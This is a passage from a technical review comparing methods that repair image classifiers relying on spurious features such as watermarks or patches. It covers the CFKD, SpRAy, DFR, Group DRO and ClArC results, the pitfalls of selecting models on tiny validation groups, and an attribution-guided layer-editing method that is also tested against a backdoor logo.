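On the first three datasets, the repair clearly reduced false negatives, as it should when the feature is associated with the negative class. False positives may have moved in either direction. The Blond figures are the most informative because they identify the worst group. Every worst-group accuracy is a multiple of 1/165, and the smallest group in the test set has 165 images, so that group, presumably blond men, was the worst both before and after the repair. The average error on the other three groups fell from 12% to 6%, so the network did not identify more blond men simply by labeling more people blond.

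The symmetric datasets are more relevant to false positives. On Squares, the unrepaired network flagged nearly all the negatives that had the feature. After CFKD, no group had an error rate above 11.7%, so that group's false-positive rate fell by at least 85 points. But only 2% of the negatives in the training data have the feature, so on similar data the original overall false-positive rate was about 2%. The repaired network's overall rate could be anywhere between nearly zero and almost 12%, depending on how the remaining errors divide between groups. The study also has no comparison at equal recall.

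### Labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters similar heatmaps. Only these tests in the study relied on attribution to find the affected images. They obtained usable labels for five of the nine datasets. The table shows average group accuracy with true labels, then with SpRAy's.

| Data | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
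| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |
| Mean | 69.6 → 65.7 | 71.0 → 70.2 | 77.6 → 74.3 | 79.1 → 75.8 |

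Most of the repairs still helped, but RR-ClArC lowered the Follicles network's accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%. CFKD, which uses no group labels, averaged 85.0% across these five datasets.

SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect on Squares, where the feature is simple and covers most of the picture. On symmetric Smiling, it marked 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, and only 6 of them did. Unsmiling faces with the watermark are the negatives with the feature, the group an engineer most needs to find to reduce false positives. Delzer and Bender got no usable labels for gender.

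Even these results needed a lot of human guidance. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps, after trying many settings and network layers. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and a team without that knowledge might not recognise the right map.

In some cases where SpRAy seemed to fail, it may have found other spurious features. In one Camelyon17 set, it grouped images by a black bar that appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue, and in the Blond sets it often grouped them by background colour. Delzer and Bender describe the bar as a distraction from the tint. But a debugging tool should detect a mark that appears in only one class, and the network may well have used the bar. The study had no labels for it, so it could not check.

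Methods other than SpRAy also work without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares its own method with two others, GEORGE and ExMap. Delzer and Bender tested none of the three, and say they know of no broadly applicable alternative to SpRAy apart from labelling by hand.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

Every repair method except CFKD used average group accuracy on the validation images to choose among trained versions of the network. With two images in the smallest group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that classifies half of such images correctly has a one in four chance of getting both right. A search over 100 settings that all produce networks with this accuracy would then yield about 25 networks that look perfect on this group.

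Validation data sometimes ranked better networks below worse ones. On Follicles, P-ClArC would have reached 81.1% instead of 76.6% with a different way of calculating v, but the worse version scored higher on the validation images. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC did 7 points better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the search produced a network about as good as the best one trained with true labels, but it ranked twelfth on validation data.

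The problem was worst for RR-ClArC because it has the most settings, including a λ that ranged from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes to them made large differences. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, which probably helped make its results steadier. P-ClArC takes only a minute or two to retrain, so researchers can try many versions quickly, but each extra version adds another chance of picking one that scored well by luck.

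CFKD uses a different criterion, the share of edited validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the classifier relies on the watermark, the edits will change the watermark, and the teacher will reject them. In the 2023 experiments by Bender and colleagues, this measure rose and fell with accuracy on unbiased test data, whereas ordinary validation accuracy did not.

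### How far to trust CFKD's lead

In Delzer and Bender's tests, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. The other methods had no access to such data. Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this kind of teacher is unrealistic, since anyone with unbiased data should train the classifier on it directly. In practice, a human expert would replace the network and make up to 4,000 judgements for 1,000 images with four edits each.

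The study is also not an independent test of CFKD, because Bender helped invent the method. Five of its nine CFKD results already appeared in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025). DFR's average accuracy, however, differs between the two papers on what seem to be the same tasks. It fell from 71.9% in 2025 to 63.2% in 2026 on symmetric Camelyon17, and rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles. Neither paper gives standard deviations, so differences of this size between methods may not mean much. CFKD's lead is larger than this on symmetric Squares and Smiling, but not on Follicles.

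In a control experiment in the 2025 paper, editing the images with the same kind of generator, but without guidance from the classifier, raised accuracy by 4 points on Squares and 12 on Smiling, and did not raise it on the other three datasets. Extra images alone therefore don't explain CFKD's gains. The editing method also mattered. On Camelyon17, accuracy reached 78.7% with the team's own method but never rose above the unrepaired network's 55.3% with any of three older methods.

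Repair helps less when the original network is better. On Camelyon17, CFKD added 23 points to a network trained from scratch, but only 3 to 5 points to two versions of UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images. DFR came within about 2 points of CFKD on both. Delzer and Bender trained all their networks from scratch, so their results may overstate what a team would gain with a pretrained network.

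### Editing one layer at a time

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to decide which part of a network to repair. The method needs at least one image with the spurious feature and a copy with the feature removed. It calculates integrated gradients at every layer, with the original image as the baseline and the cleaned copy as the input. Each layer's scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images, so the layers are comparable. The method then weights the scores by how much an edit could change them and picks the layer with the highest result.

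It then changes that layer's weights W so that the original image produces the same features as the cleaned copy:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the layer's input for the original image, and the method chooses Λ to make the outputs match. C summarises the layer's usual inputs, and its inverse steers the change away from directions that other images use. The method repeats both steps until the outputs are close enough or overall accuracy has dropped too far.

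Yang and colleagues added a logo to half of the training images in one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and to 60% of those in one class of ImageNet. They also used the skin lesions with coloured patches. The table gives accuracy on images of the affected class, first without the feature and then with it. The repair used 20 pairs of images for the logos and 10 for the patches.

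| Data | No repair | Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images | Attribution-guided repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, logo | 94.4%, 100% | 89.0%, 99.6% | 94.3%, 94.4% |
| ImageNet, logo | 81.3%, 91.7% | 64.6%, 75.0% | 81.3%, 83.3% |
| Skin lesions, patch | 61.5%, 87.5% | 53.0%, 64.5% | 61.0%, 62.5% |

The gap between the two figures nearly closes, so the networks rely on the feature much less. For skin lesions, however, the affected class is benign. If malignant is the positive class, the repair raised the false-positive rate from 12.5% to 37.5% on benign lesions with a patch, while the rate on those without one stayed at about 39%. Overall accuracy rose by a point, so the repaired network probably caught more cancers, and a clinic might prefer it despite the additional false alarms.

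The logo experiments do not measure false positives either, which would require adding the logo to images of other classes. Yang and colleagues did this in a separate test of backdoors, in which an attacker adds a logo to some training images and gives them a false label. After repair, the share of images with the logo that the network assigned to the attacker's class fell from 99.9% to 0.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 87.2% to 0.1% on ImageNet. Overall accuracy barely changed. Repair with a single pair of images still reduced the rates to 1.3% and 1.6%.

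These are the largest falls in false positives in either study, but they come from the least natural case, a backdoor logo that looks the same in every picture and that the network learned from deliberately false labels. The copyright tag on the horse photographs is a reasonably close real counterpart, and an engineer could erase it to make a cleaned copy. The skin patches are harder to remove, but Yang and colleagues covered them by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Gender and follicle size can't be erased this way, because removing them would mean generating a different face or redrawing the cell.
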